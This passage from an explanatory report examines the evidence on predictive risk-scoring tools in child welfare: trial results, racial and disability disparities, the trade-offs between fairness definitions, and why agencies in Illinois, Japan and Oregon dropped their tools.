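Grimon and Mills registered the six hospital measures before the trial but not a way to combine them. They acknowledge this and report results from several alternative methods. Two other weighting methods give p-values of 0.045 and 0.050. Counting each relevant visit once gives a 13 percent fall and a p-value of 0.100. None of the six measures is significant on its own at the usual 5 percent level. All six fell, but this is weaker evidence than six independent falls would be, because one hospital visit can count towards several measures.

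Much of the effect may also come from a few dozen children. With the tool, the share of children in the worst one percent on the harm index fell from 1.5 percent to about 0.6 percent, or from roughly 31 children in the control group to 16 in the tool group. If these children averaged about 6 standard deviations above the rest, the change in their number alone would produce the whole 0.05 effect. Agencies want to prevent extreme harm, but a result that depends on so few children could easily differ in another trial.

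The paper's estimate of savings is based on the same children. It counts $62,500 for each of about 20 fewer maltreated children, a total of $1.25 million, compared with about $280,000 to develop and run the tool for two years. Many of these children may already have been maltreated, so the saving per child is uncertain.

A coding error initially overwrote some families' random assignments, and the researchers dropped 238 children as a result. An attempted correction in March 2021 caused a different problem. The software now assigned children with no listed mother one by one, and if any sibling was assigned to the tool group, the whole family was too. Three such siblings had a one-in-eight chance of being in the control group (½ × ½ × ½) instead of one in two.

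The researchers adjusted for the number of siblings in these families, which should make the comparison fair again. Another 80 children moved from the control group to the tool group when families recombined. If none of these 80 would have had a relevant hospital visit, an extreme assumption that works against the tool, the effect shrinks to 0.041 and the p-value rises to 0.101. The error therefore doesn't account for the whole effect, but the result could withstand fewer other problems.

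Hospital visits are a better measure than the agency's own decisions, but they depend on someone taking the child to hospital. If the tool had made parents avoid doctors, visits would have fallen without any child being safer. Such avoidance seems unlikely, since the total number of visits barely changed. Hospital records also miss much neglect. The records used in this trial ended in June 2022, only three months after the last families joined.

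The result may not hold in counties unlike this one. Its population is 92 percent white, its median household income is about 15 percent above the national figure, and its teams already discussed referrals at length. A screener working alone through a queue of calls might use the score differently.

### Other trials

The Douglas County transcripts were part of a randomised trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, published in 2025. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills report that discussions also became slightly shorter.

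The trial was too small and too disrupted by Covid to show whether children were better off. It also assigned the score by team and day instead of by family. If half the teams had the score, a family reported three times would have a seven-in-eight chance of being screened with it at least once, so few of the most frequently reported families would have remained in a true comparison group. The trial therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the fall in injuries.

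A newer trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found a different pattern. It covered 4,752 child-referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later referrals.

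Supervisors in Northampton intervened more with high-scoring children, whereas the Colorado teams did not. The trials may have tested different decisions, since the Northampton study is about investigations rather than hotline screening alone. Its outcomes are also harder to interpret, because fewer later referrals could mean that children were safer or that some were in foster care and no longer at home, where a neighbour might have reported a concern.

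Using scores during investigations appears to have a small effect. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting a tool reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 percent. The drop could reflect less maltreatment or a change in what investigators confirmed.

### Allegheny before and after

Evaluations of the AFST compare decisions before and after its launch. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's aims included fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment was unlikely and more consistent use of data by screeners. Unlike the Colorado teams, the county's screeners investigated more of the highest-scoring referrals and fewer of the lowest-scoring ones after the launch. The high-risk protocol is a likely reason.

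Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University completed the first impact evaluation in 2019. According to Grimon and Mills, it found smaller racial gaps in the agency's interventions but less clear results for children's welfare. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes that came with it, including the protocol and new rules on field visits.

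The later Stanford study partly addresses this by using the CPS track for comparison. Case openings after an investigation fell almost as much on that track as on the GPS track. If the two tracks would otherwise have changed by the same amount, despite the pandemic and changes in county policy, the tool lowered the chance that an investigation led to an open case by only about 2 percent. Better targeting should have raised that chance, because more of the investigated families would have needed help. Neither evaluation measured injuries in a randomised comparison, so they are weak evidence for or against the Colorado result.

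### Who built, funded and tested the tools?

Vaithianathan's Auckland group built the AFST and both Colorado tools. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the Richard King Mellon Foundation, Casey Family Programs and a pool of local foundations helped pay for the AFST and its evaluation. The county hired Stanford to evaluate the tool's impact and Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, to study how staff put it into practice.

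A Princeton University research centre funded the Colorado trial. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, but they describe their study as part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The developers' centre also supplied the scores and the random assignments. Public registration and independent hospital data limit how much the developers' involvement could have influenced the findings, though neither prevented the choices about the index.

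Stanford Law School partly funded the morning-and-afternoon study, which Vaithianathan co-wrote. In Douglas County, by contrast, none of the researchers who analysed the transcripts had helped develop the tool. Three of them also ran the trial there.

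## Do the tools widen or narrow racial and other disparities?

The AFST gives high scores to Black children more often than to white children, but the racial gap in investigations did not grow after Allegheny County introduced the tool and may have shrunk. Both can be true because a difference in scores does not show whether screeners' decisions are more unequal with the tool than without it. Judging whether the score is equally accurate for both groups also requires separate evidence.

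Much of the disparity arises before a screener sees any score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that 13.5 percent of Allegheny's residents are Black, while about half of its referrals involve a Black child. Nationally, Black children are 88 percent more likely than white children to go through an investigation by age 18, and more than twice as likely to enter foster care. A screening tool does not affect who calls the hotline, so it can change only part of the disparity.

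### Is the score as accurate for Black children?

Version 2 of the AFST ranks Black children slightly less accurately than other children. Allegheny County DHS reports an AUC of 0.744 for Black children (95 percent confidence interval 0.728 to 0.760) and 0.774 for non-Black children (0.756 to 0.791). The intervals overlap a little, but a difference this large would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time if the tool were equally accurate for both groups. That calculation may overstate how certain the difference is, because siblings tend to have the same outcome.

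These AUCs compare Black children only with other Black children, and non-Black children only with each other. They don't measure calibration, which here means whether a Black child and a white child with the same score are equally likely to enter foster care.

The developers checked calibration by comparing removal rates for children the high-risk rule flagged and children it didn't. Among Black children, those flagged were 3.10 times as likely to be removed as those not flagged, and among non-Black children, 3.20 times as likely. The developers concluded that the model was not miscalibrated, but similar ratios can't establish that. In one group, 60 percent of flagged and 20 percent of unflagged children might be removed, and in another, 30 and 10 percent. Both ratios would be 3, but flagged children in the first group would be twice as likely to be removed as those in the second.

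According to the Version 2 report, the positive predictive values differed slightly by race, which suggested to the developers that non-Black children were scored too high relative to Black children. Black children were therefore removed slightly more often than non-Black children with the same score.

The score may overstate the danger Black children face at home, even though it does not overstate their risk of removal. This can happen if caseworkers and judges remove Black children more readily than white children in the same danger. The weaker link between high scores and hospital injuries among Black children is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

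### How much more often does it flag Black families?

Stapleton and colleagues calculated how Version 1's corrected scores were distributed among children referred between August 2016 and May 2018.

| Score band | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Default investigation (removal score of 18 or more) | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| High (15 to 20, including the default group) | 67.9% | 50.0% |
| Low (1 to 9) | 10.3% | 24.2% |

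The ACLU's audit found a similar difference between households under a later version of the tool. The Version 2 report gives a comparable figure, 36.8 percent, but describes it once as the share of Black children whom the tool flags and once as the share of flagged children who are Black. The first description fits the other analyses better.

A difference in flag rates alone is not evidence of error. It could reflect greater danger, perhaps because of poverty. It could also arise because public agencies hold longer records on Black families than on other families living in the same conditions, for instance on behavioural health or time in jail. Both probably contribute. Equalising the rates would be the right correction only if longer records explained the whole difference.

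### Why can't a score be fair in every sense?

*Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis, 2023) lists seven definitions of fairness that could apply to child welfare, and notes that researchers do not agree on which to use when. Two of these definitions conflict. Calibration requires that a given score correspond to the same risk in every group, while equalised odds requires that all groups have the same sensitivity and false positive rate.

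In an invented example, a tool screens 100 referrals from each of two groups, and removals are more common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Removals among flagged referrals | 25 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| Removals among the others | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Base rate | 30% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 25 of 30 (83%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| False positive rate | 25 of 70 (36%) | 10 of 82 (12%) |

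The tool is perfectly calibrated between the groups, since in both, flagged families have a 50 percent risk of having a child removed and unflagged families have a 10 percent risk. But among families that would not have had a child removed, the tool is three times as likely to flag those in group A. It also misses a much larger share of the removals in group B.

No adjustment can remove this conflict entirely. Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value gives:

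false positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value]

Suppose the positive predictive value is 50 percent and the sensitivity 60 percent in both groups. The false positive rate must then be about 26 percent in group A and 13 percent in group B, because only the base rate in the formula differs between them. In general, groups with the same predictive value and sensitivity can have equal false positive rates only if their base rates are equal or the tool never flags a family wrongly.

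An agency could set a different threshold for each group so that both had, say, a sensitivity of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent. Flags would then be correct 56 percent of the time in group A and 40 percent of the time in group B, so screeners would see the same notice for families at different risk. Calibration matters most to screeners, who have to interpret the scores, while parents facing a needless investigation have more reason to care about the false positive rate.

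### Unequal treatment without a tool

The base rates in such calculations are rates of removal, and removal depends partly on how agencies treat families. Baron, Doyle and colleagues studied this in Michigan in 2024, using decisions people made without a predictive risk model. According to a summary by Rittenhouse and colleagues, calls involving Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls involving white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Screeners accounted for up to 19 percent of that disparity.

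This finding means that professional judgement is not a neutral standard for evaluating a score. It also means that a model trained on removals in such a system can reproduce the unequal treatment even without race as an input, by giving more weight to records that are more common among Black families.

Screening accounts for 19 percent of the disparity, which limits how much a hotline tool could reduce it. If screeners stopped contributing to the disparity altogether, it would fall only from 55 percent to about 45 percent, because most of it arises from decisions after screening.

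Unequal treatment probably does not fully explain racial gaps. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that real differences in maltreatment, closely tied to poverty, are a primary cause. In several studies, the gaps shrank or reversed after accounting for income.

### What changed when Allegheny introduced the AFST?

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the racial gap before and after August 2016, using 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They counted a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named at least one white child and no Black children. Leaving out the control variables, their model is:

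screened in = β₀ × Black + β₁ × After + β₂ × (Black × After) + constant

*Black* is 1 for a Black referral and 0 for a white one, and *After* is 1 if the referral came after the launch. β₀ is the gap before the launch, β₁ is the change for white referrals, and β₂ is the change in the gap.

Before the tool's launch, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black referral than a white one. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. The screen-in rate fell by about 4.0 points for Black referrals and 0.7 points for white ones. Among referrals with similar allegations, callers, ages, family sizes and scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and shrank by 3.1 points.

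The gap narrowed most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, from 9.2 to 3.2 points. Screeners investigated more of these referrals after the launch, and the gap narrowed mainly because the increase was larger for white families. This fits the design of the high-risk protocol, which sets the same default for every family above the threshold. Among the 29 screeners who handled at least 20 referrals in both periods, racial gaps also varied much less from one screener to another after the launch. Several of these screeners had very large gaps before it.

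The comparison assumes that, without the tool, the screen-in rates for Black and white referrals would have changed by the same amount. The timing only partly supports crediting the tool with narrowing the gap between those rates. The gap fell sharply in the annual figures for 2016, but the tool launched seven months into that year. The gap was already unusually small in the quarter just before the launch, and it did not clearly fall from that level afterward. For all scores combined, it widened again in later years, although the reduction among high-scoring referrals lasted.

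The researchers then looked at removals within three months. Investigators do not see the score, so it could affect removals only by changing which families they visit. On the GPS track, the removal gap of 3.7 points narrowed by 1.9 points. To allow for other changes in the county, the researchers subtracted the change in the gap on the CPS track, where the county investigates every referral whatever its score. This gave a reduction of 1.7 points, or 48 percent of an earlier gap of 3.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to an increase of 0.1, so the result is not quite statistically significant. Because of the erased CPS records, this comparison has only 19 months of data before the launch.

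The estimated effect on removals is also large compared with the effect on screening. About 9 percent of the investigated GPS referrals led to a removal within three months. If the affected referrals were typical, narrowing the investigation gap by 3.3 points would narrow the removal gap by only about 0.3 points. The tool could have had a larger effect by changing which families screeners chose within each racial group, for instance by replacing low-risk white families with high-risk ones, but if it didn't, something else must have contributed.

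Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that both Black and white children were better off. After the launch, the share of referrals that were screened out but led to a removal within six months fell by 22 percent for white referrals and 11 percent for Black ones. However, removals were becoming rarer anyway. The paper's figures imply that removals on the CPS track fell by about 25 percent after white referrals and 20 percent after Black ones, so the tool may have contributed little to the drop in missed cases. The evidence that the tool reduced needless investigations is stronger. The share of referrals that were screened in but not substantiated fell by 18 percent for both groups, while the equivalent share rose on the CPS track.

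The two authors who built the AFST disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data-analytics company. The Associated Press article *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) quoted an unpublished analysis by the developers that found "no statistically significant effect" on the disparity in investigations. The later paper may have had better data, but the change in findings is a reason to want an independent team to repeat the analysis.

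### Why did the county report a 73 percent reduction?

*Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, a summary from Allegheny County Department of Human Services, reports that the tool reduced the racial gap in removals by a much larger 73 percent, from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points. This figure covers only screened-in referrals, while the 48 percent covers all GPS referrals. The 73 percent figure probably comes from an earlier draft of the same research. An April 2024 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues already gives the 48 percent, but its abstract still refers to removal rates "for investigated referrals".

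Counting only investigated referrals is misleading because the tool affects which referrals are investigated. Suppose an agency investigates 40 Black and 40 white families and removes children from 4 of the Black families (10 percent) and 2 of the white families (5 percent). If the tool then leads the agency to screen out 20 white families that would have kept their children, the white rate rises to 2 in 20, or 10 percent. The gap disappears, although the agency still removes children from the same six families. The 48 percent figure avoids this problem because its denominator includes screened-out families.

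### What if screeners had simply followed the score?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared screeners' actual decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else. They chose 15 because the county's display labelled such scores "high", and because the rule would select about as many children for investigation as the screeners did. The rule would have selected 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 in the screeners' decisions. The rule's gap at 15 was among the largest for any threshold from 10 to 20, but its gap was larger than the screeners' at every threshold in that range.

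Stapleton and colleagues repeated the comparison using the county's corrected data, and the extended 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports a similar comparison. The table shows the percentage-point gap between Black and other children in each analysis.

| Analysis | Counts | Before the tool | With the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Referrals | 10.9 | 7.6 | – |
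| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Referrals | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Children | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |

With the corrected data, the rule with a cutoff score of 15 no longer matched the screeners' workload. It would have screened in 58 percent of children, while the screeners screened in about 47 percent of the Black and white children. The 15-point gap comes from an analysis that kept the overall screen-in rate the same, so it is the better estimate for the score alone.

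The other two analyses found little or no change in the gap after the launch, but they cover shorter periods, and their estimates are probably too imprecise to rule out a 3-point reduction. The 2019 Stanford evaluation also found a smaller screening gap, though Cheng and colleagues report that it found racial differences in accuracy might have grown. None of these studies found evidence that the tool widened the gap in investigations.

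Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out why workers departed from the score. Workers described weighing the whole situation and discounting records they thought irrelevant. A companion article, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant to the present.

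*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that workers responded to the score in much the same way whatever the child's race. In the original data, they screened out 22 percent of all Black children when the hypothetical rule would have screened them in, and screened in another 16 percent when it would have screened them out.

A smaller gap does not show that the workers' judgement was better than the score, because any process that follows the score only loosely will reproduce less of its racial gap. If an agency followed the score for half of its referrals and tossed a coin for the others, the 15-point gap would be halved, even though a coin toss involves no judgement. Cheng and colleagues did find that accuracy differed less by race in workers' decisions than under the rule, but they warn that the outcomes used to measure accuracy depend partly on whether the agency investigated.

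Cheng and colleagues presented their comparison as hypothetical. Critics are right that it can't measure the tool's actual effect, but it is useful to an agency deciding how much weight to give the score. Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, dismissed the research as describing a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county uses the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues likewise object that nobody designed the AFST to work without people.

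The two sets of findings are also easier to reconcile than this dispute suggests. In an invented example, 40 of an agency's 100 referrals for Black children score high, as do 20 of its 100 referrals for white children.

| How the agency decides | Black referrals investigated | White referrals investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement alone | 24 high + 24 other = 48 | 8 high + 32 other = 40 | 8 |
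| Judgement, with a default for high scores | 30 high + 24 other = 54 | 15 high + 32 other = 47 | 7 |
| Score alone | 40 high | 20 high | 20 |

When staff rely on judgement alone, the agency investigates 60 percent of high-scoring Black referrals and 40 percent of high-scoring white ones. The default raises both rates to 75 percent, which removes the gap among high scorers and slightly narrows the overall gap. If the score alone decided which referrals to investigate, families with the same score would be treated the same, but the overall gap would be much wider because more Black families score high.

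The effect of a score on disparities therefore depends on the rules for using it. In Colorado, which had no default, Grimon and Mills found that disparities narrowed among low-scoring children instead, but the trial included very few Black children.

### Poverty and disability

The Version 2 report compares accuracy only by race, so much less is known about other groups. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also compared screen-in rates by neighbourhood poverty. In neighbourhoods where more than 20 percent of families lived in poverty, the rate fell from 66 to 58 percent after the launch. Elsewhere it fell from 61 to 57 percent. The gap shrank from 5 points to 1, but the regression analysis found no clear sign that the tool was responsible. Screening by the score alone would have produced a gap of 11 points.

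For parents with disabilities, the main concern is the data the tools use. According to the Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), the AFST had at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and records of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that people with disabilities can qualify for. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits discrimination based on disability, including mental illness and intellectual disability.

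Several people filed civil-rights complaints about the AFST in autumn 2022. One was Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer representing a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. Anonymous sources told the Associated Press that lawyers in the Justice Department's civil rights division had encouraged complaints and asked how the tool worked. The department declined to comment, and the county said the department had not contacted it. No public finding about the tool appears to have followed.

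The county defended the disability data as predictive and said that parents with disabilities may need extra support. Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objected that such data measure characteristics people can't change rather than how they parent. The county's argument is weaker because a high score leads first to an investigation, not to an offer of help. The ACLU's finding that behavioural-health records add almost nothing to the overall ranking also weakens the case for using them.

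The Justice Department found that Arizona's child-safety agency discriminated against parents with disabilities. In one instance, the agency delayed returning a young child to a mother with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder because of general concerns about her conditions, not anything specific she had done. The case involved no algorithm, but a model that raises a score because of a diagnosis also applies a general pattern to an individual parent. It is unsettled whether that breaks the law when the score only informs a decision to investigate.

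### Māori children in New Zealand

New Zealand was debating these tools before Allegheny had one. Vaithianathan and colleagues designed a model there to predict whether the authorities would confirm that a child had been maltreated by the age of five. The government dropped the plan after it emerged that the head of the Ministry of Social Development opposed it, writing, "These are children, not lab rats." Emily Keddell, a professor of social work at Otago University, later concluded that the model would probably have flagged more Māori families and added to the stigma they face. Vaithianathan told the Associated Press that she was open to such criticism and had worked extensively with Māori researchers.

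The most specific evidence comes from a government project to identify newborns whose families might need preventive services. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis report that 69 percent of the children the model ranked in the top 5 percent for risk were Māori, compared with 61 percent of the children known to have been maltreated by the age of two. They take this to mean that the model selected too many Māori children.

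The figures do not establish that, because a perfectly calibrated model can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example of two groups, group A accounts for 50 of the 70 flags (71 percent) but only 30 of the 48 removals (63 percent), even though a flag means the same risk in both groups. When base rates differ, the group with the higher rate tends to make up a larger share of the highest scores than of all cases with the outcome. To find out whether the model overstated the risk for Māori children, researchers would have to compare rates of later maltreatment among Māori and other children with the same score.

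Even that test would rely on maltreatment the authorities knew about, and what they know depends on whom they watch. Another New Zealand study found that a model would refer a larger share of Māori children than staff did at the time, but found no explanation for the difference.

The New Zealand models left out ethnicity, but that does not remove its influence, just as leaving race out of the AFST does not remove the influence of race. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis favour using ethnicity during development to detect and correct unfairness. Developers can correct it by adjusting the training data, the fitting method or the finished scores. Adjusting the data could conflict with legal requirements that personal records be accurate, and for any of these methods somebody must first decide which kind of fairness to aim for.

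## What does an agency need for a tool to work, and why have some been dropped?

To get a useful score, an agency needs enough past cases to train and test a model, records that its software can find in time, and staff who can act on the result. Illinois and Japan stopped using their tools after staff found the scores unusable. New Zealand and California rejected models for ethical reasons, and Oregon's reasons for dropping its tool remain unclear. In 2026 the US federal government began paying ten more jurisdictions to try predictive models, and Idaho introduced one statewide.

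### How many past cases are enough?

The number of removals matters more than the number of referrals, because a model can learn what leads to a removal only from cases in which one happened. This is a problem for small counties, as Idaho's figures show. Idaho Voices for Children's *How the Child Welfare System Works in Idaho* (2024) lists 24,431 referrals for fiscal year 2023. According to the Heritage Foundation (2026), the state assesses about 15,800 cases a year, and about 1,400 placements follow. That is an average of about 32 placements a year in each of Idaho's 44 counties.

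Suppose the state and an average county each collect four years of data, train a model on 70 percent of the cases and test it on the rest.

| | Average county | Whole state |
|---|---|---|
| Cases assessed | 1,440 | 63,200 |
| Placements | 127 | 5,600 |
| Placements in the training set | 89 | 3,920 |
| Placements in the test set | 38 | 1,680 |
| 95% range around a measured AUC of 0.76 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.75–0.77 |

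Allegheny's training set contained about 13 removals for each of the 451 candidate variables. With the same variables, Idaho would have about 9 placements for each, and the average Idaho county would have one placement for every five variables. LASSO would still produce a model for the county, but it would probably keep only a few variables, and it might keep different ones with another four years of data.

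The county also couldn't tell how good its model was. When cases without the outcome far outnumber the *n* cases with it, the standard error of an AUC of *A* is approximately:

standard error ≈ A × √[ (1 − A) ÷ ((1 + A) × n) ]

For an AUC of 0.76 and 38 placements, this gives a standard error of 0.046. The margin of error is about twice that, or 0.09, so the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.85. The real uncertainty would be greater, because siblings often enter care together.

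A statewide model solves this problem, and the Colorado developers took this approach when they pooled the trial county's records with those of other counties. But counties differ in how readily they remove children, so the same score can mean a different risk in each. Each county therefore needs to compare the shared model's predicted number of removals with the actual number. With 127 placements over four years, the average Idaho county could detect an overall error of about a fifth or more, but not a smaller error or one that affected only some kinds of family.

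### Records, definitions and timing

Erin Dalton, who runs Allegheny County's human services department, told StateScoop that states hesitate to adopt models because they fear their data are poor. In her experience, the systems for sharing data between agencies matter more. Such sharing may matter more for a model like Allegheny's, but Colorado's model ranked children about as well using little beyond child-welfare records. More basically, an agency needs to link its own records so that it knows when three referrals concern the same family.

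Those records also need to mean the same thing in every office. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment*, by Kishimoto and Kudo (2025), cites a December 2020 survey of Japan's child guidance centres, the public offices that handle reports of abuse. Nearly all the centres used a risk-assessment form when deciding whether to take a child into temporary custody. But they completed the form at different stages and used it in different ways, and only about a tenth of those using it took steps to keep ratings consistent. A model trained on such forms would treat an answer given before a home visit as equivalent to one given afterwards.

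More than 90 percent of the centres that responded did not analyse their operational data. Kishimoto and Kudo question whether developing AI should have been the priority when this basic work was not being done.

Even an accurate score can't inform a decision if staff receive it afterwards. Since July 2020, child guidance centres in Japan's Mie Prefecture have used AiCAN, a tablet app developed from about 6,000 earlier cases. In February 2022, a nursery reported suspected abuse of a girl whom a centre had once taken in as a baby because her mother could not care for her. Staff decided not to take the girl into custody because her bruises were slight and her mother seemed willing to accept guidance. The app produced a score of 39 percent the next day. The girl died in May 2023, and police arrested her mother.

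A review commissioned by the prefecture found that staff had barely used the app's analysis, although press reports had suggested that they left the girl at home because of the 39 percent. There was no sign in the login records that the caseworker or a manager had checked the analysis on the day of the decision, and results normally took until the next day. The company said its software displays results immediately, so the delay may have come from how the prefecture ran the system. The review recommended making better use of such tools.

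A worker could also easily have misread the 39 percent figure as reassuring. It meant that 39 percent of similar children had been taken into custody in the past. In fiscal year 2022, centres nationwide dealt with 214,843 abuse reports and took children into custody because of abuse 29,860 times, or about 14 times for every 100 reports. If Mie's rate was similar, 39 percent was nearly three times the average.

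### Maintenance, capacity and evaluation

A model needs people to maintain it once it is running. The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the notice setting the terms of the new federal grants, requires each agency to plan how it will recalibrate its model, check that its risk thresholds suit local conditions and allow staff to override the result. An agency without its own analysts has to pay the developers or a contractor to do this work for as long as it uses the tool.

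The initial cost is modest for a state but could be high for a small county. A proposed statewide tool for Pennsylvania would have cost $520,000 to develop and implement, according to the Associated Press, compared with about $280,000 over two years for Colorado's tool. These sums exclude the cost of acting on the scores, which can be much larger. Before Idaho's rollout, the legislature approved 63 new child-welfare posts as part of a $23 million investment, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Department of Health and Welfare hiring 63 positions*.

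If an agency has no spare capacity, a more accurate score may only help staff identify children they can't help. Mie's two temporary-custody facilities had 35 places in total. Kishimoto and Kudo note that centres often have no room for a child even when the assessed risk is high.

Agencies also need to plan an evaluation before they launch a tool, because a fair comparison is hard to construct afterwards. Oregon introduced its hotline score while merging its local hotlines into one, changing its screening practice and hiring 70 percent new staff from outside child welfare. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety Along the Life of a Case* (2019) acknowledges that making these changes together could make it hard to identify the effect of any one of them. If the state had introduced the score for a random half of families, the other changes would have affected both halves about equally.

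### Illinois: impossible probabilities

The nonprofit child-welfare provider Eckerd Connects developed Rapid Safety Feedback in Hillsborough County, Florida, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool*. In Illinois, Eckerd and the technology company Mindshare used the tool to give each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100. The state's Department of Children and Family Services described the score as the child's risk of death or severe injury within two years.

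More than 4,100 children received a probability of 90 percent or higher, and 369 children under nine received 100 percent. Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017), quoting the Chicago Tribune, reports that the alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers.

The numbers can't have been real probabilities. If they had been, at least 3,690 of those 4,100 children would have been killed or severely injured. Eckerd had analysed about 150,000 cases, and at Allegheny's rate of 0.05 percent, only about 75 of them would have involved a death or near-death. Severe injuries are more common than near-deaths, but probably not by enough to close that gap. Even if the tool had ranked all 75 of those children in the top group, more than 98 percent of its most urgent alerts would have been for children who neither died nor nearly died.

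Eckerd Connects replied that a score measured how closely a case matched past cases of death and serious harm, and that the wording on the state's screen had been "confusing". It also pointed out that the 4,100 cases were less than 3 percent of those it had analysed. That is a reasonable defence of using the tool to choose cases for review, but the screen had shown caseworkers a probability of death. Eckerd said it had recommended that experienced reviewers, not front-line staff, use the results.

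DCFS ended the $366,000 programme in December 2017. According to the Associated Press (2017), the department's director, Beverly Walker, said that the tool "didn't seem to be predicting much" and had missed the bad cases. Eckerd blamed errors in the state's data and said the department had acknowledged them. The department's next steps give Eckerd's explanation some support, because it set out to change how it indexed and linked investigations and considered asking for a law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations.

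The state also failed to act on the warnings. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes families whom the department sent to private agencies for support at home, some of them rated as having a 99 percent probability of a child's death or serious injury. The agencies' contracts did not let them refuse a case, and the department offered no extra money. The inspector general argued that such ratings should have prompted a closer look at whether the child was safe at home, regardless of their statistical value.

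### Japan: scores that managers did not trust

Japan's national project, separate from the one in Mie, also concerned temporary custody. The Children and Families Agency had a nearly complete prototype by March 2024, after the government had spent about 1 billion yen (roughly $7 million) over several years. A worker entered which of 91 items applied to a case, such as whether and where the child was injured and how the carer behaved. The model, trained on about 5,000 abuse records, scored the need for custody and the chance of further abuse from 0 to 100.

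Ten local governments then tested it on 100 of their past cases, according to Kishimoto and Kudo's summary of the agency's own December 2024 account. Senior staff thought the custody score was too high in 13 cases and too low in 41. In another 8, the tool gave a range too wide to be useful.

The 62 cases show how often managers disagreed with the score, and managers can be wrong too. Some may also have remembered how the case ended, which the model could not know. Even so, the result became widely known in March 2025 as an error rate. *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025), for example, reported that the tool was incorrect in about 60 percent of cases.

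The disagreements were still a serious problem. Scores were too low three times as often as they were too high, and some of the cases scored too low were grave. The government had wanted the tool mainly to support inexperienced staff, who would be the least able to recognise that a low score was wrong.

This was partly because the 91 items left out important signs such as weight loss. They also recorded whether a child was injured but not how badly, so a faint bruise and a severe one on the same part of the body could be recorded identically. Adding items would have meant more data entry than staff could manage. Outside experts also thought that 5,000 records were too few for something as varied as abuse.

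Local governments had warned the health ministry about some of these difficulties when it consulted them before building the tool. The ministry's slides *On the Use of AI in Child Abuse Cases* (2022) list their concerns as differences between AI and experienced workers' judgement, the quality and standardisation of past data, and the cost.

The agency postponed the release because it concluded that centres were unlikely to use the tool and that the tool could lead to wrong decisions. It wants a future version to learn from written descriptions instead of tick-boxes, and in the meantime it has funded AI software to transcribe and summarise interviews and phone calls.

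Kishimoto and Kudo argue that agencies should decide before they start which results would make them stop. The English researchers set such a standard in advance, and their models failed it. The AFST would have failed it too, so an agency has to choose a standard that fits the decision the tool is meant to support.

### Oregon: a disputed explanation

Oregon introduced its Safety at Screening Tool, modeled on the AFST, in 2018. Its score estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care or be the subject of a future investigation, and hotline workers could disregard it. On 19 May 2022, the agency's deputy director, Lacey Andersen, told staff that they would stop using the tool by the end of June.

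The decision looked like a response to criticism because it came three weeks after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's scores. Oregon senator Ron Wyden had also raised concerns about bias, and he welcomed the decision as a sign that the agency took them seriously, according to PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*.

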